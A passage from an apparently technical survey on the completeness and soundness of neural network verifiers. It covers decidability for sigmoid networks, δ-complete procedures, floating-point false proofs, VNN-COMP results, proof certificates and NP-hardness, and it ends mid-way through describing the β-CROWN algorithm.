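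In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT's developers limit their claim of completeness to ReLU networks, although the tool also accepts sigmoids and softmax.

### What logic says about the exact question

A better splitting rule might not be enough, because no one yet knows whether any algorithm could be complete for smooth networks. A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm answers each one correctly in finitely many steps.

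Verification is known to be decidable for ReLU networks. Linear real arithmetic is the set of statements that use real variables, addition, multiplication by rational constants, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". The equation y = ReLU(z) can be written in it as "(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0)". *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) proves decidability using automata that read real numbers as infinite strings of digits.

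The language can express more than robustness. One of Bollig's examples is a network with three hidden neurons that computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. Another network of the same shape, with different weights, only approximates the maximum, returning 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Linear real arithmetic can express the claim that this network stays within 0.5 of the true maximum for all inputs between 0 and 100, so an algorithm can decide whether the claim is true.

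Sigmoids use the exponential function. In the 1950s the logician Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the function e^x. He had already found one for statements without e^x. His question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, is still open.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) that verifying networks with sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU activation functions is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication, order and e^x is decidable. NLReLU is defined as NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

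Given an algorithm for Tarski's problem, one direction follows by replacing each equation y = σ(x) with (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, treating tanh and NLReLU similarly, and using the algorithm to decide the resulting statement.

The other direction has to build multiplication and exponentials out of activation functions. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) equals ln x. For x between 0 and 1, Isac and colleagues use the inverses of the sigmoid and tanh:

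σ⁻¹(x) − 2tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

The left side expands to ln x − ln(1 − x) − ln(1 + x) + ln(1 − x) + ln(1 + x), and everything but ln x cancels. Logarithms then give multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b, and signs can be handled case by case. A query can then use multiplication and logarithms to describe the function e^(1/(1+x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that deciding statements with this function would be enough to solve Tarski's problem.

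This second direction depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only sigmoids, tanh and ReLUs, the theorem therefore shows that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable, but not that a negative answer would make it undecidable. Isac and colleagues list removing NLReLU as future work. They also cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

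The theorem's queries are also more general than asking whether f ≥ 0 on a box. They can require two neurons to have exactly equal outputs, and the construction of the logarithm relies on this. For f ≥ 0 on a box, bisection settles every case except f* = 0, so the only uncertainty is whether that case can be recognised.

*Verisig* (2018) points to Schanuel's conjecture, a long-standing open problem in number theory. The conjecture says roughly that exponentials satisfy no algebraic relations beyond those that follow from the ordinary laws of exponents. If it is true, Tarski's theory of the reals with exponentiation is decidable, and so is verification of sigmoid networks. The conjecture matters because an algorithm can compute a quantity to a million digits and get only zeros, but this doesn't prove that the quantity is 0 unless an unexplained coincidence can be ruled out.

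Training raises the same difficulty. According to *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023), for sigmoid networks, deciding whether any weights fit given data is equivalent to Tarski's problem. With sine activations, this problem is undecidable. The result does not carry over directly to verification on a bounded box, because training may choose arbitrarily large weights, while a verifier receives fixed ones.

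### Two answers that may overlap

Since the exact question may have no algorithm, Gao, Avigad and Clarke proposed in 2012 to ask a slightly weaker one. In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* they consider a formula that describes a violation, here "some x in C has f(x) < 0", and a tolerance δ > 0 chosen by the user. A δ-complete procedure always ends with one of two answers:

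- "unsat", which means that no x in C has f(x) < 0, so the property holds;
- "δ-sat", which means that some x in C has f(x) < δ.

Both statements are true when f* is at least 0 but below δ, and the procedure may then return either. This freedom makes the problem decidable. Moving the threshold alone would not help, because deciding exactly whether f ≥ −δ is the original problem with a different output bias. Gao and colleagues proved that δ-complete procedures exist for formulas over bounded domains, provided a program can compute the formulas' functions to any desired accuracy. Sigmoid, tanh, sine and the exponential function qualify. *Verisig* relies on this result. It recasts a sigmoid network as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete jumps, to obtain a question that a δ-complete solver can answer.

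A verifier can also apply the tolerance to the "holds" answer instead. It then answers "violated" only if it has an input with f(x) < 0, and "holds up to δ" once the global lower bound reaches −δ. The table shows which answers each arrangement allows.

| Worst-case value | Tolerance on violations (Gao and colleagues) | Tolerance on proofs |
|---|---|---|
| f* < −δ | δ-sat | violated |
| −δ ≤ f* < 0 | δ-sat | violated, or holds up to δ |
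| 0 ≤ f* < δ | unsat or δ-sat | holds up to δ |
| f* ≥ δ | unsat | holds up to δ |

For the constant ReLU network on [−1, 2] with m = 0 and δ = 0.01, bisection raises the global lower bound to about −0.0104 after six rounds and about −0.0052 after seven. A verifier that accepts proofs up to δ therefore stops after the seventh round, having proved f ≥ −0.01. This does not prove f ≥ 0, because a network with a worst-case value of −0.005 also satisfies f ≥ −0.01. If users read "holds up to δ" as "verified", the verifier is no longer sound.

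Now let m = 0.001, so that the property is true and f(x) = 0.001 for every input. With δ = 0.01, a procedure with a tolerance on violations may stop at the first input it tests and report "δ-sat", a possible violation, because f(x) is less than δ, although f is never negative. With δ = 0.0005, no input has f(x) < δ, and ten bisections prove the property. A user could halve δ after every "δ-sat" until the answer changes. If f* is positive, the answer must become "unsat" once δ is no larger than f*. But if f* = 0, "δ-sat" remains permissible for every δ, so the user may have to run an endless series of short searches instead of a single endless one.

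### Charon's guarantee

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues brought this idea to neural network verification in *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019). Their verifier, Charon, first runs a gradient search for an input with a low value of f. If it finds an x with f(x) ≤ δ, it returns x as a δ-counterexample. Otherwise it bounds and splits the region in the usual way. A policy learned from earlier verification problems chooses the type of bound and the place to split. They prove that Charon always terminates with either a proof of the property or a δ-counterexample, provided that splitting keeps shrinking the regions and the bounds converge to the true outputs as the regions shrink.

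The reason fits in a few lines. Let e be the most by which the lower bound L of a region can fall below the value of f at any point in it. As regions shrink, e tends to 0, because the bounds converge and f is continuous. Consider a region small enough that e < δ, and let x be the input that Charon tests there. If f(x) ≤ δ, the search stops. If f(x) > δ, then

L ≥ f(x) − e > δ − δ = 0,

and Charon discards the region. No region below a certain size is ever split again, so the tree is finite. The argument makes no use of linear pieces and works equally well for sigmoids. It also does not need the gradient search to succeed, since any tested point will do.

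Charon's δ applies to the network's output, whereas Gao and colleagues' tolerance applies to every inequality and equation in the formula. The difference can be large when the formula has a separate variable for each neuron. For the constant network, such a formula is m + x − a + b < 0 with a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). The weakened formula lets a and b each deviate by δ and replaces the 0 on the right with δ. It has a solution whenever m − 2δ < δ, so with δ = 0.01 a solver may answer "δ-sat" for any m below 0.03, three times the margin at which Charon could do so. In a deep network, later layers can magnify deviations from earlier layers much further. Substituting the definitions into a single expression for f avoids these deviations but produces long formulas that interval methods bound poorly.

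### A margin that is zero by design

For most properties f* = 0 would be a coincidence. In control engineering it can be part of the specification. Suppose a neural network steers a system, such as a pendulum, towards an equilibrium at x = 0, and let F(x) be the state one time step after x. Engineers prove stability with a Lyapunov function V, which is 0 at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. The function to verify is

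f(x) = V(x) − V(F(x)),

which should be positive except at x = 0. At the equilibrium the state does not move, so f(0) = 0. Hence f* can never be positive on a region that contains the equilibrium, however good the controller is. Pendulum dynamics contain a sine, so activation splitting cannot rescue the proof even if the controller is a ReLU network.

The usual remedy is to cut a small region around the equilibrium out of the input set. For a one-dimensional example of how large this region must be, let V(x) = x² and F(x) = x/2, so that f(x) = (3/4)x². Outside the interval (−r, r), f is at least (3/4)r², so a δ-complete solver is certain to prove the property there only if (3/4)r² ≥ δ. With δ = 0.001, the default in dReal, a solver based on the work of Gao and colleagues, r must be at least about 0.037. Reducing δ to 0.000001 lowers this minimum to about 0.0012. Because f is so flat near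 the equilibrium, making δ a thousand times smaller makes the region only about 32 times narrower.

The proof then shows that V falls by at least a fixed amount at each step while a trajectory stays in the verified region, so the trajectory must reach the hole. It does not show that the state settles at 0. For example, a continuous controller could halve the state when |x| ≥ r, send every state with r/2 ≤ |x| ≤ r to the point at distance r/2 on the same side, and leave states closer than r/2 where they are. This controller passes every check outside the hole, but a state can stay at distance r/2 from 0 forever. In other systems, a step from inside the hole could lead back out, so a full proof also has to bound how far the state can go from there.

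Engineers can sometimes close the hole with a different argument. In the example, f(x)/x² = 3/4 for every x ≠ 0, so dividing by x² replaces a margin that shrinks to 0 with a constant one. For a smooth system, a linear approximation at the equilibrium and a bound on its error serve the same purpose. Faster search does not close the hole. The α,β-CROWN team reports in Kaulen and colleagues that Clip-and-Verify cut both problem size and running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, but solving more subproblems cannot make f positive at a point where it is 0.

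### Who chooses δ

Gao and colleagues defend δ-answers on practical grounds. Models of physical systems are never exact, and a design that is safe by a margin of less than δ may be unsafe once friction or sensor error shifts the result by δ. A "δ-sat" answer is therefore a useful warning even when the property is formally true. An "unsat" answer is still a proof and means exactly the same as "verified" in a complete verifier.

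This defence is convincing for controllers. It is weaker for classifiers, where the network under test is the program that will run and its weights are known. A classifier also gives δ no natural unit. Multiplying the last layer by 100 multiplies every score difference by 100 but leaves every classification unchanged. With δ = 0.01, a verifier can report a possible violation when the margin is 0.001, but it is guaranteed to prove the same property once scaling raises the margin to 0.1. A tolerance of 0.01 is therefore hard to interpret unless the user also reports how large the score differences usually are.

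The objection that users set δ by convenience is a serious one, because small tolerances require so much computation. On the five-input constant network with m = 0, a proof up to δ = 0.001 by longest-edge bisection needs about 4,000 times as many boxes at the kink as a proof up to 0.01. A user with a deadline has a strong incentive to pick the larger value, or to raise δ until the run finishes.

How much harm this does depends on which side carries the tolerance. When the tolerance is on violations, a large δ produces more false alarms but no false proofs, and anyone can evaluate f at the returned input to see whether the violation is real. When tools disagree, the competition counts a claimed violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample, so an input with f(x) = 0.001 would not qualify. When the tolerance is on proofs, a large δ hides real violations, and the user receives no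 input to check. Such a result should be reported as f ≥ −δ, with the value of δ filled in.

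## Rounding errors and solver tolerances

The finiteness proof for activation splitting requires exact arithmetic, but most verifiers, and the networks they verify, compute in floating point. A floating-point number has a fixed number of binary digits, so the computer rounds most results. The errors are usually tiny, but an error larger than the margin can change the computed sign of f* and reverse the verifier's answer. Unlike the tolerance of a δ-complete verifier, which the user chooses, rounding errors depend on the hardware, the software library and the order of the operations.

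### Three calculations that can disagree

In the statement f ≥ 0, f can be either the function that the weights define over the real numbers or the one that a particular computer evaluates in floating point. The verifier's calculation of bounds on f has its own rounding errors.

The constant network f(x) = m + x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how the three can differ. Let m = 10⁻⁹. Over the real numbers f(x) is 10⁻⁹ for every x, so f* is positive. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so consecutive numbers between 1 and 2 are about 1.2·10⁻⁷ apart. At x = 1 the result depends on when the computer adds m:

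- If it adds m to x at the start, the sum 1.000000001 rounds to 1. Subtracting ReLU(1) leaves 0, and m has disappeared.
- If it adds m at the end, it computes 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 exactly, and the result is 10⁻⁹.

A property that required f > 0 would therefore hold at x = 1 only if the computer added m at the end.

The weaker property f ≥ 0 can fail too. The network has no bare x and computes it as ReLU(x + 1) − 1. Take x = 1 + 2⁻²³, the next 32-bit number after 1. There x + 1 lies exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the usual rule rounds it to 2. Even if the computer adds m at the end, it gets

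(2 − 1) − (1 + 2⁻²³) + 0 + 10⁻⁹ ≈ −1.18·10⁻⁷.

The executed network thus has a counterexample that the network over the real numbers lacks. A verifier that splits on ReLU(x) and uses CROWN cancels the terms in x symbolically and returns the bound 10⁻⁹, which is correct over the real numbers. It therefore reports "verified", even though the executed network violates the property.

Rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic can also produce a wrong result. With m = −10⁻⁹, the property is false at every input. If the verifier adds the constants of the propagated function in the order m + 1 − 1, it gets 0 instead of −10⁻⁹ and returns "verified". It is then unsound even for the network over the real numbers. In the 64-bit format, the spacing just above 1 is about 2·10⁻¹⁶, so the same failures are still possible but require an m much closer to 0.

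### Tolerances in mixed-integer solvers

Mixed-integer solvers add errors that are much larger than rounding. In the encoding described earlier, with s as the variable that is either 0 or 1, an unstable ReLU with input z and output y satisfies

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ us,  y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

A floating-point solver accepts any s within an integrality tolerance of 0 or 1, for example within 10⁻⁵, because it cannot enforce exact integer values. A user without tight bounds may also replace both u and −l with one large constant, known as big-M.

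With a big-M of 1000, the solver may set s = 10⁻⁵ and treat it as 0. The third constraint then allows y up to 1000 · 10⁻⁵ = 0.01. A neuron with z = −5 is inactive and should output 0, but in the solver's solution it may output 0.01.

This lowers the computed minimum on the constant network from m to m − 0.01. If m = 0.001, the solver reports a violation of a property that holds. If the true interval [−1, 2] replaces the big-M, the minimum drops by at most 0.00002, and the solver no longer reports the violation.

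The integrality tolerance only enlarges the set of permitted neuron values. Every real run of the network still satisfies the constraints, so the exact minimum over the enlarged set cannot exceed f*. The solver may return a false counterexample, but running the network on the returned input shows that it is false.

Other errors can produce false proofs. A solver usually stops when its best solution and its proven lower bound are close enough. Suppose f* is −0.00003, the best solution has value 0.00002, and the proven bound is −0.00004. A verifier that uses the solution's value instead of the bound will wrongly return "verified". Rounding can also make a subproblem's constraints look contradictory, causing the solver to discard it.

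| Error | Effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The solver tolerates a fractional s or a slightly broken constraint | It allows neuron values that the network never produces | False counterexample |
| The verifier rounds a neuron's interval inward | It excludes some real runs | Threat to soundness |
| The verifier rounds a lower bound up | The bound may exceed the true minimum | Threat to soundness |
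| The verifier rounds a lower bound down | The bound is valid but weaker | The subproblem may stay undecided |
| The solver wrongly declares a subproblem infeasible | The search skips part of the input set | Threat to soundness |
| The computer rounds while running the network | The program differs from the function that the verifier analysed | A proof may fail in use, and a counterexample may not reproduce |

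According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker who designs a network can exploit numerical errors in a verifier's solver to obtain a false proof.

### False proofs at nearly zero margin

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, conducted an early systematic search for false proofs about networks that had not been designed to fool a verifier. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates the problem into a mixed-integer program and solves it with the commercial solver Gurobi. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small colour photographs. For each network, they looked for an image that MIPVerify certified as robust and a permitted change to that image that changed the classification when the network was run.

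They first looked for images that MIPVerify would claim to prove robust with almost no margin. At full brightness, MIPVerify proved each chosen image robust. As they darkened the image, f* fell and eventually crossed 0. They then used binary search to find two brightness levels, ideally less than 10⁻⁷ apart, where MIPVerify reported that the brighter image was robust and the darker one was not.

They then used MIPVerify to find the worst input near that image and randomly changed that input's pixels by up to 2·10⁻⁷, keeping each change that reduced the correct class's lead. Changes this small have almost no effect on the network's output in exact arithmetic, but they alter the rounding errors.

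The experiment covered 32 images from each dataset and five implementations of convolution in the PyTorch library, or 320 cases. It produced 82 false proofs, 16 on digits and 66 on photographs. The Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors, produced 32 of them in 64 attempts. In 18 cases the worst input changed the network's answer before any random search. Many of the attempts that produced no false proof failed because MIPVerify timed out before the margin was small enough.

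Jia and Rinard tuned each image to have almost no margin, so 82 out of 320 is not an error rate for ordinary images. The result does show a drawback of completeness, which is that a complete verifier has to prove properties with arbitrarily small margins, so its proofs may leave no room for rounding error. CROWN alone, which is incomplete, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones.

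Looser bounds protect only against accidental errors. Jia and Rinard obtained false proofs from CROWN when they also chose the network's weights. They reject the simple fix of verifying a slightly larger ε than necessary, because the weights can magnify rounding errors by any factor.

### An exact verifier with an inexact network

Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have prevented all of these failures. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that has a formal proof of correctness and computes entirely in exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding errors. It uses a conservative bound on how quickly the scores can change with distance, rather than a search, and certifies an image if the correct class leads by more than the scores could change within ε.

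Murray nevertheless found false certificates on all three image networks tested. The paired inputs were only about 4·10⁻⁸ to 2·10⁻⁶ apart. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates at the usual distances, such as 0.3 for digits. Rounding errors were too small to matter in practice for these naturally trained networks.

Rounding mattered once Murray changed the weights. The altered digit network adds a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancels the addition in the output layer. Over the real numbers this has almost no effect, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so small differences between the scores can be lost. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before the change. The certifier, which analyses the real function, still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search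 refuted 24 of those certificates. On similarly altered networks for clothing images and colour photographs, it refuted 204 and 370 certificates respectively. Since the search can miss counterexamples, these counts are lower bounds.

### Networks that depend on precision and order

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs are correct for the network's function in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they are correct for the deployed program. To test practical soundness, they built networks that behave normally on some systems and give wrong answers on others.

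The number format alone can change the result of a calculation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more significant binary digit than the format can hold. In 64-bit arithmetic it is 1. A network that contains such a sum can therefore produce different outputs in the two formats. One of the test networks classified 98.11% of digit images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other.

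The order of addition can have the same effect. GPUs divide a long sum among many units, and the order in which they combine the parts may depend on the software, the hardware and the batch size (the number of images processed together). On one GPU setup, the accuracy of a network whose output depended on this order rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the batch size increased from 1 to 10.

The researchers ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images per network. The verifiers included MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, which extends β-CROWN with cutting planes. A configuration passed if it verified none of the images as robust. All ten failed on the network that depends on precision. On the three order-dependent networks, all ten passed the easiest test, four passed a harder one, and none passed the hardest.

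A verifier can fail these tests even if it handles its own rounding correctly. Consider the sum 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. Evaluated from left to right, every step is exact and the result is 2. A verifier that follows this order and rounds each bound outward gets the interval [2, 2]. But a system that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones separately loses both to rounding and returns 0, which lies outside the interval.

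When the calculation starts with 2²⁴, outward rounding gives the interval [0, 4], which contains both results. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic covers the deployed result if it uses the same order of operations and rounding rules as the deployed network, but can miss the result if the order is unknown. Soundness over the real numbers, or for one fixed 32-bit calculation, therefore doesn't guarantee soundness in every deployment.

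The result on the hardest network is open to an objection, because the network behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried. The verifiers failed to allow for an order of addition that none of those environments used. Szász and colleagues reply that the orders a complex system might use are hard to list, so a verifier should cover all of them. This argument is convincing if an attacker supplies the network, but less so if its developers trained it normally.

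They also suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard. A verifier can be sound without finding that order, because a standard error bound covers every order. For n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most (n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For the four numbers above this is about 6, so the result must lie roughly between −4 and 8. The bound is loose, and it doesn't cover methods such as Winograd convolution, which do more than reorder a sum.

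### Counterexamples that depend on the hardware

The same problem arose in the annual competition without any attacker. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that networks gave different outputs for some counterexamples on different hardware, so an input could violate the property on one machine but not on the one used to evaluate the results. They had not noticed this in earlier years.

One of the two published sets of results accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on the evaluation machine, and the other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the scores and the number of incorrect results for the main track.

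| Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Score, 10⁻⁶ | Incorrect, zero tolerance | Incorrect, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

The tolerance swapped NNV and nnenum in fifth and sixth place. For every tool, the number of credited proofs fell by exactly as much as the number of incorrect results rose. This happened because once the organisers accepted a counterexample from one tool, another tool's "unsat" on the same instance counted as incorrect. The number of violations credited to each tool did not change.

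The detailed results for zero tolerance contain contradictions. On one image benchmark with 200 instances, NNV received credit for proving 190 and α,β-CROWN for finding violations in 29, so at least 19 instances were counted as both proved and violated. On another benchmark with 100 instances, PyRAT received credit for 97 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 5 violations, an overlap of at least two. With the tolerance, NNV lost exactly 19 proofs and PyRAT exactly two.

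The contradictions also explain why α,β-CROWN's score rose although its answers stayed the same. A tool's score on each benchmark is a percentage of the best tool's points. NNV's disputed proofs had raised the highest point total on the 200-instance benchmark, which left α,β-CROWN with a score of 67.9.

Some errors have causes other than rounding. NNV's developers report that for larger networks they also used a method with only probabilistic guarantees, so NNV's disputed answers may not have been proofs. SobolBox relies on sampling, and its developer describes its "unsat" answers as unsound.

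PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic. If the two disputed violations exist only within the tolerance, PyRAT's proofs were correct and the relaxed rule penalised them.

Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the problem, so a property that holds exactly may fail after the organisers relax it. The 2026 competition therefore required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly and recomputed the output with fixed software on a CPU. An exact violation could count against other tools' proofs. A violation that held only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ earned full points but did not count against those proofs, so two tools could still score for opposite answers on a borderline instance.

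In the main track of 2026, Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955 incorrect results, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. These totals include violations reported without a counterexample, which probably account for many of Agate's incorrect results. The totals don't separate rounding errors from programming mistakes.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Comparing tools exposes a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. Two of the 2025 benchmarks don't have this limitation because their designers knew the correct answers in advance.

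The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 100 random logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, each as a ReLU network with one hidden layer. A violation exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 instances correctly. PyRAT found all 50 violations but proved only 9 of the 50 true properties. SobolBox found 10 violations and gave 33 incorrect answers. Every coordinate of a violating input must be 0 or 1, and floating point represents both exactly, so the benchmark probably tests a tool's logic more than its rounding.

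Every property in SoundnessBench is false, so an "unsat" answer probably indicates a bug. The designers planted counterexamples that are hard to find with standard gradient attacks. The benchmark can catch false proofs, but a tool that always answered "unknown" would never fail it.

### Rounding outward and computing exactly

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To cover the deployed program too, it must allow for the largest rounding error that can occur when the network runs.

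A verifier's allowances for rounding error accumulate through the layers. Murray measured the effect on GPUPoly, a public verifier in ERAN that accounts for floating-point execution. In 32-bit arithmetic, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of five image networks.

Murray's method bounds the sensitivity of the real function and the rounding error of the program separately. It lost few certificates, except on colour photographs, and took milliseconds per input. Measuring a 64-bit run of the network in advance recovered most of the certificates lost on the photographs. The method is incomplete because it never splits the problem. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is separate, unverified Python code.

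Outward rounding makes branch and bound incomplete. Suppose rounding lowers the bound of a fully split subproblem from slightly above 0 to slightly below. No ReLU is left to split, so the verifier has to answer "unknown". It could repeat the calculation with more and more digits, which would eventually settle any case where f* is not 0. But if f* = 0, it might continue forever, like input bisection on the constant network.

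Linear and mixed-integer solvers can search for multipliers in ordinary floating point and use outward rounding, which is slower, only to evaluate the final bound. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid lower bound, as in β-CROWN, so errors in finding them can weaken the bound but can't make it wrong. Neumaier and Shcherbina described safe bounds of this kind in 2004. The verifier also has to compute the neuron intervals safely, because they appear in the constraints.

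In 2020, Jia and Rinard considered safe bounds more feasible than exact solving and expected verification with them to be nearly complete. They also noted that existing solvers of this type performed poorly and that nobody had applied them to neural networks.

Exact rational solving removes the verifier's rounding errors and restores the finiteness proof, but Jia and Rinard list three obstacles. It is probably too slow for large networks, the verifier also has to derive the neuron intervals exactly, and the result holds only for a program that runs the network in exact arithmetic. They knew of no deep learning library that offered one.

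Jia and Rinard propose making a network's execution exact by restricting its weights to multiples of some number s₁ and its activations to multiples of s₀. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If an implementation's error is always below half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact result on every machine. With s₀ = s₁ = 1/16, the possible results are 1/256 apart, so rounding corrects any error below 1/512, or about 0.002.

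A quantised network rounds its activations by definition, so it is not continuous and needs a verifier designed for it. Sound and complete methods exist for networks whose weights and activations take only two values. Jia and Rinard say that researchers have studied robust training much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record a proof that each subproblem contains no counterexample, which a much simpler program can then check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues introduced this approach for neural networks in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), using proofs based on Farkas's lemma.

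For the constant network, the record needs only the earlier split on the sign of x and one inequality for each half: ReLU(−x) ≥ 0 where x ≥ 0, and ReLU(−x) ≥ −x where x ≤ 0. Each gives f ≥ m on its half.

The checker must confirm that the two cases cover the whole interval and that each inequality follows from the network's constraints. In a larger proof, the verifier supplies a multiplier for each constraint, and the checker adds up the weighted constraints in exact fractions. It doesn't repeat the search or solve any linear program. If rounding has made a multiplier inaccurate, the check may fail, but it cannot confirm a false property. If the check fails and the verifier can't repair that part of the proof, the property remains undecided.

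The proof grows with the number of leaves in the search tree. A search with 37,000 splits, like Reluplex's on the aircraft networks, has about as many leaves. With 1,000 multipliers per leaf, its proof would contain about 37 million numbers. The verifier also has to prove any neuron intervals that the leaves rely on.

Elboher and colleagues later published a 2025 paper on proofs for verifiers that first simplify the network, and a paper by Duong and colleagues on generating and checking proofs appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings in 2026. Ladner and colleagues cite all three works and call mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers a longer-term goal of the competition. For now, the organisers can check a claimed violation by running the network, but they have no comparable test for a claimed proof.

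A checker of this kind confirms a statement about the network evaluated in real arithmetic. With m = 10⁻⁹, it would correctly accept the proof for the constant network, even though the 32-bit program would return a negative value at x = 1 + 2⁻²³.

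## Time and memory limits

Even with exact arithmetic, a complete verifier may take too long to be useful. The definition of completeness assumes unlimited time and memory, but real runs stop at a time limit, such as a minute or an hour, or when memory runs out, and some stop without an answer.

### Why faster computers do not solve the problem

The finite-tree proof allows up to 2^N leaves for N unstable ReLUs. A verifier that had to visit every leaf, at a million per second, would need 18 minutes for N = 30, 13 days for N = 40 and about 36,500 years for N = 60. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more ReLUs in the same time.

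Good bounds let real searches skip most of the leaves, but because the problem is NP-complete, probably no method can do this for every network. Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness in 2017, which Sälzer and Lange later corrected and extended. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the question is whether some input violates the property, and the proof is a list of signs, one for each ReLU's input. Once the signs are fixed, a computer can confirm the violation in polynomial time by solving one linear program.

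A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. Because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also provide a fast way to solve many problems in scheduling, routing and logic. Researchers have looked for such a method for decades without finding one.

### A logical formula as a network

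The SAT ReLU benchmark from the 2025 competition shows how the translation works. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and clauses that each contain three variables or their negations, such as "a or b or not d". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true.

Kaulen and colleagues describe random formulas with v variables and between v and 5v clauses, where v ranges from 2 to 100. A formula with c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs. One output checks the clauses, assuming every input is 0 (false) or 1 (true). The other is positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The construction below uses the same number of hidden neurons but combines both checks in a single output f.

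Each clause gets one neuron. For "a or b or not d" it is

t = ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − d)).

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, t is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Fractional inputs would defeat this test. If every input is 1/2, the three terms in each clause add up to 3/2 and every clause neuron outputs 0, so even a contradictory formula looks satisfied. Two more neurons for each variable x prevent this:

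p = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

For x between 0 and 1, p is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. The output is

f = (sum of all t) + c · (sum of all p) − 1/2.

Rounding an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 moves it by p. This changes each clause neuron by at most p, so the sum of all t rises by at most c·p, while the penalty falls by exactly c·p. Rounding therefore never increases f, so f reaches its minimum at a point where every input is 0 or 1. At any such point, f is the number of false clauses minus 1/2. The minimum f* is −1/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/2 otherwise, so the sign of f* determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

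The margin is always at least 1/2, so tiny margins do not cause the difficulty of verification here. A δ-complete procedure with δ = 1/2 would have to solve the same formulas.

For ReLU(2x − 1), the upper side of the triangle relaxation is the line y = x, so the relaxed value of p can be 0 at x = 1/2. The first bound is therefore −1/2 for every formula, satisfiable or not, and the verifier has to split to make progress. Splitting on 2x − 1 separates x ≥ 1/2 from x ≤ 1/2, which amounts to trying "true" and "false" for that variable.

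NP-completeness is a worst-case result and does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. A formula with 100 variables has about 1.3·10^30 possible assignments, yet three tools in the competition solved all 100 instances of the benchmark.

A violation always has a short proof, but no known form of proof is short for every property that holds. A finished search tree, together with its linear programs, proves that a property holds. If some branching rule always produced a tree of polynomial size, every true property would have a short proof and NP would equal co-NP, which most researchers consider unlikely. So even a verifier that always chose the best possible split would probably need trees larger than polynomial size for some networks.

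### How the β-CROWN loop ends

The published algorithm for β-CROWN contains exits that its completeness theorem does not mention. Wang and colleagues give it five inputs: the function f, the input set C, a batch size n, a tolerance δ and a maximum number η of open subproblems. It works as follows:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound for the whole problem, and put the problem on the list.
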